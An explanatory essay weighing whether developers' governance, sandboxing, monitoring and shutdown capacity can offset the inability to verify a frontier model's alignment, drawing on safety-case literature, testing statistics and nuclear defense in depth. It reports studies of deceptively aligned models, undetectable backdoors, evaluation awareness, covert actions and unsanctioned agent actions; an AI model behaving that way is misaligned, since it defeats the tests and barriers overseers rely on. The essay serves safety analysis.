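# Whether organizational assurance can compensate for unverifiable AI model properties

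## Safety cases and the evidence they rest on

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it manages the risks of its most capable AI models from training to release. The company wrote that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing. Sandboxing means running a model in a closed computing environment that should prevent it from reaching the internet or the company's other systems.

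A model is aligned if it acts as its developers intend, even when unobserved or in unfamiliar situations; otherwise it is misaligned. Alignment is also a field of research, which The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), describes as training a model to take reliable actions in intended ways. Whether a model is aligned is a model property, meaning a fact about the trained model itself, as is whether it can design a pathogen. Nobody can yet show, with the confidence the stakes require, that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, are aligned. Developers test heavily, but test conditions never perfectly match actual use, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

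Security and sandboxing are different because a company can inspect them directly. Organizational assurance is evidence of this kind. It concerns the developer's governance, security, containment, emergency response and capacity to shut a model down, rather than the model itself. If a developer has plenty of this evidence but cannot show that its model is aligned, has it shown that its work is safe?

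### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated context. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them too.

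A baby's crib can illustrate the parts of a safety case. The maker claims that an infant can safely sleep in it unattended. Its evidence is measurements of the gaps between the slats, the height of the rail and the load at which the base gives way. The argument has to connect these measurements to the claim. An infant might slip between the slats, climb over the rail or fall through the base, but the gaps are narrower than an infant's body, the rail is higher than an infant can climb, and the base holds many times an infant's weight. A critic can then check whether the maker has left out a hazard, such as toxic paint. The context also matters, because the same crib may be dangerous for a three-year-old.

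AI developers and researchers have adopted the safety case, sometimes without the argument that links its claims to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who have a background in safety engineering, point to one framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Their larger complaint is that much of the work on AI safety cases treats a system as safe to release because the developer could not find anything wrong with it at the point of release. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and a test such as firing birds into it is one step among many.

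That comparison gives some support for counting the developer's conduct as evidence. But the comparison is limited because an engine maker can usually identify which physical hazard a design decision removes, while an AI developer often cannot do this for a training decision.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that several leading developers refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but few have adopted them in earnest, and experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI. It also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organizations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. This is a problem for any safety case that rests on a company's controls, because a written procedure doesn't show that anyone follows it.

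OpenAI has since gone further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. It said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines do not cover internal use or public release, as The Indian Express noted. They therefore fill part of the gap that Feakins and colleagues complained of, but they are not yet the continuous case, from design to decommissioning, that safety engineers have in mind.

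### Who has to prove what

A safety case can be voluntary, but it is required under the principle of affirmative safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how this would work for AI. A regulator names the categories of risk that concern society and sets an acceptable threshold for each. The developer must then present evidence that its activities keep each risk below its threshold. If the evidence falls short, the developer may not proceed, even if nobody has found any sign of danger.

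Not understanding a system therefore counts against its developer. Wasil and colleagues adopt the rule from general risk management that a poorly understood part of a system is itself a source of risk, and they quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen unexpected damage on earlier flights that returned safely. Feynman argued that a danger that did not cause a catastrophe last time may do so next time, unless someone completely understands it.

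Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill in the United States. According to the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside review. The Department of Commerce would have to go to a federal judge to stop a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, so doubt about a model's alignment would not be enough to stop it.

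OpenAI and Anthropic both moved closer to affirmative safety at the end of November 2026. OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before training, let the government block unsafe models, and set safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further. Common Dreams summarized the outline in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), alongside the views of critics who want an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Both proposals leave open what a sufficient demonstration would contain.

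Wasil and colleagues give illustrative thresholds for acceptable risk. The threshold is 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control, possibly causing human extinction. It is also 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. For a sense of scale, they cite Amodei's 2023 estimate that the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI was about 10 to 25 percent. That estimate is at least 10,000 times the 1 in 100,000 threshold, though the two are not directly comparable because the estimate covers AI as a whole and the threshold covers a single developer's activities.

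The threshold of 1 in 100,000 has no time period attached, so the total risk it allows is unclear. American regulators, by contrast, require reactor designers to show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. If the threshold is the risk per developer per year, ten developers working for ten years run a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000. If it is the risk per model, and each of those developers trains ten models a year, the combined risk over the decade is about 1 in 100.

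The figure also bounds the probability of loss of control, not directly the probability that a model is misaligned. A developer could in principle meet it by showing either that its model is almost certainly aligned or that a misaligned model would almost certainly do no great harm under the developer's management. The figure does not determine which of these arguments a developer may rely on.

### Evidence about the model and evidence about the developer

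Wasil and colleagues divide the evidence for an affirmative safety case into two kinds, technical and operational. Technical evidence concerns the model, and they sort it by whether it comes from the model's behavior, its internals, or the process that trained it.

Behavioral evidence comes from a model's outputs. It grows stronger as testers try inputs that are more numerous, more varied and closer to real use, and stronger still when they deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, which is known as red teaming. One of the paper's examples is the sandwiching experiment, in which a novice gives the feedback that trains a model to do a task, and an expert then examines the result. The expert can tell whether the model has learned to do the task correctly or only to produce answers that look correct to a novice. The experiment simulates a problem that developers expect to face when models know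 more than the people who train them.

Evidence from a model's internal workings is meant to reveal what its behavior cannot. Wasil and colleagues describe two models with identical outputs over some set of situations. One follows its developers' instructions, while the other, which they call "deceptively aligned", follows them when it is monitored and disregards them when it infers that the evaluator is not paying attention. Comparing outputs within that set cannot distinguish the two, so the researchers propose testing the tools used to examine internal workings. Using only those tools, developers would have to identify the deceptive models in a group, perhaps a hundred models with an unknown number of deceivers. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which such methods had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety.

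The main hope the paper describes for the training process is systems that are safe by design, with mathematical proofs about the architecture, code or hardware. Developers now offer more modest evidence. OpenAI's September guidelines advise cleaning the training data and ensuring that training does not reward models for exploiting flaws in their tests. Although this evidence describes the developer's actions, it is technical because it is meant to support a conclusion about the finished model's properties.

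An assessment now under way at OpenAI shows what claims about a model property look like in practice. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not incentivize subversion.
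- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Even here, the model's properties are hard to separate from the developer's, because whether anyone would detect the reasoning depends partly on how legible it is and partly on how well OpenAI monitors it.

The paper classes evidence about the organization as operational and identifies three parts of it: information security, safety culture and emergency response capacity. Information security matters because thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and put them to dangerous use. Safety culture is the degree to which an institution gives safety problems the attention they deserve. Here the paper draws on the nuclear industry, where international teams visit a plant, watch its procedures, interview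 its staff and review its record of past decisions. Emergency response capacity is the ability to detect and manage sudden risks. It includes plans to alert government officials and "kill switches" that would halt an experiment or withdraw a model.

The authors write that operational practices "also play an important role" and could contribute to a safety case. Their conclusion asks developers to show both that they understand how their systems work and that they have adequate safeguards, and they do not say that operational evidence can replace technical evidence. They also do not say how much weight each should carry, or what a regulator should do when one is strong and the other nearly absent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly combines the two. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well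 they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Information security in the 2024 paper is mostly about keeping outsiders away from the model, whereas the sandboxes in OpenAI's November 2026 account are meant to isolate the model from everything else. The three operational parts that Wasil and colleagues discuss do not include this kind of containment, which has since become central to the assurance developers offer.

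### What organizational assurance comprises

A fuller list, drawn from company policies and recent practice, runs as follows.

- Governance: rules on who recommends, decides and oversees, which under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and a board committee.
- Halting conditions: commitments to stop development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards for them, one of the shared features that the evaluation group METR lists in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
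- Safety culture: the habits that decide whether staff raise safety problems and managers act on them.
- Security: protection of model weights and internal systems against theft and intrusion.
- Containment: technical and physical limits on what a model can reach or affect, such as the stronger isolation of workloads and networks that OpenAI described in August 2026.
- Monitoring: surveillance of a model's activity in order to detect and respond to concerning behavior, one of three safeguards, with alignment and security, in the summary by Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).
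- Emergency response: plans that fix whom to alert and what to do when a risk appears suddenly.
- Shutdown capacity: the ability to detect a problem, decide to stop a model, and stop it before it does serious harm.
- Independent checks: review by outsiders with access to the company's models, records and staff.

Containment is a barrier, a measure that prevents or limits harm even if the model is misaligned. Governance and safety culture affect whether the company builds its barriers properly, maintains them and uses them when doing so is expensive, but they do not act on the model itself.

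Specialists disagree about when such evidence counts. Feakins and colleagues read earlier work by Hilton and others as implying that arguments from organizational and training culture are relevant only for low-capability systems. They suggest that one could argue the reverse, that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it needs a safe organization around it. Both positions can be partly true, since a capable model may increase the need for a good institution while reducing what that institution can achieve.

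There are two opposed views on whether organizational assurance can compensate for unverifiable model properties. One is that a developer with strong enough governance, security and shutdown capacity can show that its work is acceptably safe without first showing that its model is aligned. On this view, OpenAI's reliance on sandboxing is a legitimate basis for going ahead while alignment remains unproven.

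The other answer is that no institution can compensate for an unknown and possibly catastrophic property of the system itself. On this view, a developer has no adequate safety case until it can establish enough about the model, however well it runs everything else.

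## What makes a model property unverifiable

Both of these answers assume that alignment cannot be verified with current methods, which is a weaker claim than that it is unknowable. The assumption rests on three obstacles. Results in computer science limit what any procedure can prove about a program's behavior, statistics limits what a finite number of tests can support, and a capable model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. The mathematical obstacle is the weakest of the three for the models that companies actually train, although it sounds the most final.

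### What mathematics rules out

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no single procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. This result is known as Rice's theorem.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone with a perfect safety checker could take any harmless program, add one unsafe action after its last step, and submit the result to the checker. The new program reaches the unsafe action only if the original one stops, so the checker's verdict would show whether the original stops. Since no procedure can do that for every program, no perfect safety checker exists.

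*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. The paper recommends that developers build alignment into a system's architecture instead of imposing it on a finished model. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any formal framework rich enough to describe a fully general AI system contains true statements about the system's safety that cannot be proved.

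Neither argument settles whether a property of one particular model can be verified. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to an earlier paper that relied on the same theorem. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers have proved that a particular operating system correctly implements its specification, although no procedure could do this for all programs. CSER conceded that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice.

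A deployed language model is also finite, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. It reads a limited amount of text and calculates with limited precision, so in principle someone could check its response to every possible input. In practice there are too many inputs, since a model that reads up to 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10 to the power of 500,000 of them. The checker would also need a rule for deciding which responses are acceptable, and nobody has one for open-ended work.

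Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to such models and relies instead on the fact that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard. On a standard assumption in computer science, this means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows manageably with the size of the network. A particular network may still be easier to verify, and software tools already prove properties of networks over restricted sets of inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also allows that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

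Agarwal also argues that no checker can be fast, approve every aligned system and reject every misaligned one. Her example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "1" if the number exceeds a threshold. She counts it as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those two values. A checker that tests no input in that range cannot distinguish them, so it must approve both or reject both.

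Anyone who can open the classifier and read its threshold will know the answer immediately, so the argument applies only to inspectors who see just the outputs or cannot interpret what they find inside. Inspectors of today's models are mostly in that position, but advances in the science could change this.

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input carries a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector will find. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the company can get any application approved by slightly altering the last digits of the amount requested.

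One of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An inspector who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the altered model differs from the original. Another construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has the complete model and its training data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. They proved this stronger result for two simple types of network, not for large language models.

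Both proofs concern classifiers trained by a malicious party, and both rely on standard cryptographic hardness assumptions. They show that some bad models can pass every feasible inspection, but not that a typical model is one of them. They also give no reason to think that ordinary training would hide a flaw behind a cryptographic key.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since narrowed the threat. Many attackers plant a backdoor only by mislabeling examples in the training data. The paper proves that a defender who has the model, and as many labeled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that sets off such a backdoor by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. In experiments on four language models, the defender could recover every backdoor that worked. But an inspector who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has no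 examples of the trigger, and so can't use this method.

One remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss is to verify the training run, including the source of its random numbers, instead of the finished model. This provides process evidence, meaning evidence of how carefully someone made a thing, which can support a conclusion that inspecting the model cannot. The remedy is resource-intensive and works only when the trainer supplies computing power for a standard algorithm. It would not reveal a flaw that arose by accident in an honestly conducted training run.

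### How much a clean test record supports

If proof is out of reach, a developer can test. Suppose that a model fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set that probability equal to 5 percent:

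(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Zero failures in n trials therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials would produce zero failures less than one time in 20. To support a claim of less than 1 failure in 100,000 trials, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

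A developer can run 300,000 short test conversations. But the threshold of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues proposed applies to the risk of a catastrophe across all conversations, not in each one. If a model will have a billion conversations, and any of them could lead to catastrophe, the risk in each must be below about 1 in 100 trillion. Testing that directly would take 300 trillion trials without a failure.

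Some problems are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment, as Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of staying hidden through 10,000 tests. With a million uses a day, it would appear about ten times a day.

Engineers did this arithmetic long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, a typical requirement for flight computers. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see one failure.

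Butler and Finelli of NASA found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight computers process ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures should lead an observer to expect. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the observer begins with no useful knowledge of that rate. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the probability of surviving a further period t is then

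t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some period without failure has only even odds of running for the same period again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, the probability of another 1,000 is one half. Establishing even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires first observing a billion hours without failure.

An observer who begins with real knowledge can do better, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only 1,000. That person must essentially believe the system is that reliable before the test starts.

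The developer's record gives only limited support for that belief. If an organization's methods have succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else about them, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next product a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After eight successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 10. They considered even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones. AI developers deliberately make each generation more capable than the last, and they cannot be sure that the earlier models were successes in the relevant sense.

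Finding and fixing failures brings diminishing gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are rarely triggered and slow to find. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long failure-free period can restore confidence. This risk seems greater for neural networks, because training away one behavior alters weights that many other behaviors depend on.

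Some of these limits have loosened. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made extensive simulated testing feasible. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the claims testers can support depend on the system and the evidence. But when more testing is possible, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program judging the results is correct. AI developers face the same problem. They can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, but a million trials in an unrealistic environment, or with a grader that misses subtle sabotage, may provide very little useful evidence. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft could not solve this problem by testing either, so they had to find other grounds for accepting software.

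### A subject that can recognize a test

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials represent real use. Testers of ordinary software try to draw inputs from the same range that users will supply. But a language model may detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and this may change its behavior even when the task is realistic.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot in transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than in chats. This is unfortunate because loss of control is most likely to begin with agents.

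*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, presents evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests, and it is hard to say how much.

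Anthropic reported a similar problem in the system card, or test report, that it published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. This figure would miss any cases in which the model suspected a test without mentioning it.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers a partial answer. Anthropic's researchers identified internal patterns associated with a model treating its situation as a possible test. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This method lets a developer estimate how much a good result depends on the model detecting that it is being observed, which goes beyond what Wasil and colleagues could report in 2024.

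With this method, researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found, so a model that also represents its suspicion in some other way remains suspicious. *We have no science of safe AI*, by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, similarly considers interpretability in general useful but unable to provide strong assurance. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and there is little reason to expect their successors to be worse at recognizing tests.

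A model's ability to recognize tests can greatly weaken the statistical evidence from testing. If a model misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real, and it recognizes nine tests in ten, then only 30,000 of 300,000 clean trials carry any information about how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its rate of misbehavior rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the unrecognized tests are a fair sample of real situations. If the model recognizes every test in which it could do serious harm, the trials provide no evidence about how it would behave in real situations of that kind.

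Tests are far better at showing that a model has a bad property than at ruling one out. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with safeguards switched off. That is 8 percent of runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent. One clear case would have been enough to refute the claim that the tested system never acts beyond its instructions. The rate applies only to those tests, not to a product with its safeguards on.

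If all 122 runs had been clean, the 3/n rule would have supported only a failure rate below about 2.5 percent. The institute would have needed roughly 2,500 times as many runs, all clean and representative, to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. Retraining the system until the ten failures disappeared would not help much, because the developer would then have a new system and have to start counting again.

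### Unverified is not the same as unknown

Test results are still useful. A property is unknown if the evidence gives no reason to think it more or less likely, but tests do provide some evidence about alignment. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned. The model then passes a set of tests that an aligned model would always pass and a misaligned one would pass half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of misalignment falls to about 11 percent. Evaluation awareness weakens this evidence. If a misaligned model would recognize most of the tests and pass 90 percent of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 18 percent.

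Evidence from several sources can add up if the sources do not share the same weakness. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* considers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing aligned. It suggests that if all the evidence looked favorable, this might lower the probability of scheming to around 3 percent, but it gives only about a 15 percent chance of the evidence turning out so well.

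These are one person's judgments, but they give a sense of how much more evidence is needed. The author calculates that a developer would need further evidence favoring safety by 13 to 1 to bring existential risk down from 3 percent to 0.25 percent. Reaching 1 in 100,000 by the same method would take a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. This evidence could come from the model, if interpretability improves enough, or from barriers that would keep a scheming model from doing serious harm.

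## When one safeguard can compensate for another

A developer that cannot verify its model's alignment may argue that other safeguards compensate for this. "Compensate" can mean two things here. For example, a laboratory might have tried to weaken a dangerous virus but be unable to confirm yet that it succeeded. A sealed cabinet protects the staff whether or not the virus is still dangerous. Records showing that the technicians followed every step of the procedure make it more likely that the virus is harmless, but they don't protect anyone if it is still dangerous.

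The cabinet is a barrier, and the records are process evidence. Organizational assurance contains both.

### Barriers and process evidence

The components of organizational assurance divide as follows.

| Component | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Process evidence | Good rules for decisions make careful training more likely but do not restrain a model |
| Halting conditions | Process evidence | A commitment to stop has no effect on a model until someone carries it out |
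| Safety culture | Process evidence | Staff who raise problems may catch a flaw during training |
| Security | Barrier | It stops thieves from taking a model's weights and a model from copying them elsewhere |
| Containment | Barrier | It limits what a model can reach |
| Monitoring | Barrier, if a response follows | An alarm limits harm only if a person or a program acts on it |
| Emergency response | Barrier | It limits harm that has already begun |
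| Shutdown capacity | Barrier | It ends the model's activity |
| Independent checks | Process evidence | Outsiders may find mistakes that the company missed |

Process evidence can also be about the barriers themselves, such as when outside reviewers confirm that an alarm works. Such evidence, like evidence of an excellent safety culture, is a good reason to trust the existing barriers more, but it does not count as an additional barrier.

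### How several barriers combine

Defense in depth means using several successive barriers so that no single failure leads to disaster. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea to armies that slowed an enemy with several defensive lines instead of one strong one. It gives the example of a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however much effort goes into making that one engine reliable. Using engines of different types lowers that risk further.

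The same reasoning is attractive for AI, because no single barrier would have to be nearly perfect. The risk from a misaligned model is

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(all barriers fail | misaligned)

where the vertical bar means "given that the model is". The formula leaves out other dangers, such as criminals misusing an aligned model. It also assumes that a misaligned model that gets past every barrier will cause a catastrophe, which is pessimistic, since many misaligned models might do nothing so serious.

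Barriers fully compensate for unverified alignment if the safety case succeeds with the first factor set to 1, meaning that the developer assumes its model is misaligned and still shows that the risk is acceptable. If the case succeeds only with a smaller first factor, the barriers compensate partially, and the developer still needs evidence about the model to justify the smaller value.

Take a developer with a sandbox, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, and an emergency shutdown. Each has a 1 in 50 chance of failing against a misaligned model over the period that the safety case covers. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is

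1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/125,000 = 0.000008

That is 8 in a million, which is below the threshold of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues proposed. The case succeeds even if the model is certainly misaligned.

This would also save a lot of testing. By the 3/n rule, about 150 representative trials without a failure support the claim that one barrier fails less than 1 time in 50. So 450 trials, 150 for each barrier, seem to establish what would take 300,000 trials of the three together. The saving comes entirely from assuming that the barriers fail independently.

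A common-cause failure is the failure of several barriers together, for one shared reason. The simplest way to include such failures is the beta-factor model, which the NRC describes in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts. The model divides each component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β of the failures affects the whole group at once, and the rest are independent. If any one of three barriers is enough to prevent a catastrophe, then

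P(all barriers fail | misaligned) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ

With Q at 1 in 50 and β at one tenth, this gives

(0.9 × 0.02)³ + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.0000058 + 0.002 ≈ 0.002

The total is about 2 in 1,000, some 200 times the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. To meet the threshold now, the developer needs

P(misaligned) < 0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.005

It has to show that the chance of misalignment is below 0.5 percent. The unverified property has returned to the case.

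This requirement is demanding. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* put the chance of scheming at around 3 percent if all the evidence looked favorable, which would leave the total six times too high. Process evidence is also unlikely to close the gap. For an observer to go from a 20 percent chance of misalignment to 0.5 percent, the developer's careful conduct would have to be about 50 times as likely if its model were aligned as if it were not. Nobody has a set of models known to be aligned or misaligned from which to estimate such a ratio.

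Adding more barriers of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth barrier leaves the total at about 2 in 1,000, because the shared failures disable it too. Making every barrier ten times as reliable lowers the total to 2 in 10,000, which is still 20 times the threshold. The original three barriers could meet the threshold without any evidence about the model only if no more than about 1 in 10,000 of each barrier's failures were shared.

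The one-tenth figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it for AI safeguards. The beta-factor model is also crude, since some shared causes disable only two of the three barriers. The NRC handbook gives a more detailed formula that allows for this. If only half of each barrier's shared failures extend to all three, the total falls to about 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the threshold. Nuclear plant analysts can estimate these fractions from decades of recorded equipment failures, but AI developers have no comparable record.

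Testing could not easily show that the barriers rarely fail together. In the example, the developer would have to show that shared failures occur no more than about twice in a million trials, which takes about 1.5 million trials of all the barriers together without a shared failure. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about backup software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

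### What nuclear engineers expect from several barriers

Nuclear engineers have long disagreed about whether defense in depth should depend on how uncertain they are. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described two schools of thought, which it called structuralist and rationalist, in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter and paper written for the NRC.

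A structuralist repeatedly asks what would happen if a barrier failed, and requires another one behind it. The plant must therefore have a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely it is to need them. A rationalist sets numerical limits on risk, calculates whether the plant meets them, and then adds protective measures to cover what the calculation might have missed. On this view, a reactor could conceivably do without a containment building. The committee's members tentatively preferred the structuralist approach for the main lines of defense and the rationalist approach for details such as fire protection.

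A structuralist would require a sandbox even for an AI model whose developer had shown it to be aligned. A rationalist would require barriers in proportion to the remaining doubt, which for today's models would mean many barriers.

But neither school treats barriers as a reason to stop assessing what they contain. The committee wanted limits on core damage, on large early releases of radioactive material, and on the uncertainty in the release estimate. A strong containment building can help a reactor meet the limit on releases but not the limit on core damage. Applied to AI, this approach would limit the probability of both misalignment and catastrophe, so strong safeguards could not fully compensate for a high probability of misalignment.

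That precedent should not decide the question, because nuclear analysts can estimate how often core damage will occur. A developer that cannot make a similar estimate for misalignment has more reason to want full compensation, but it also has less to rely on if the barriers share a weakness.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. The method works very well if the versions fail independently.

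In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, decide whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

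Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

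Assuming that two programs fail independently can be badly misleading. A program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them, so it would have been useless as a backup for the first. The Irvine program failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall, so if the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

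The students had not copied from each other. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different people got them wrong in similar ways. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

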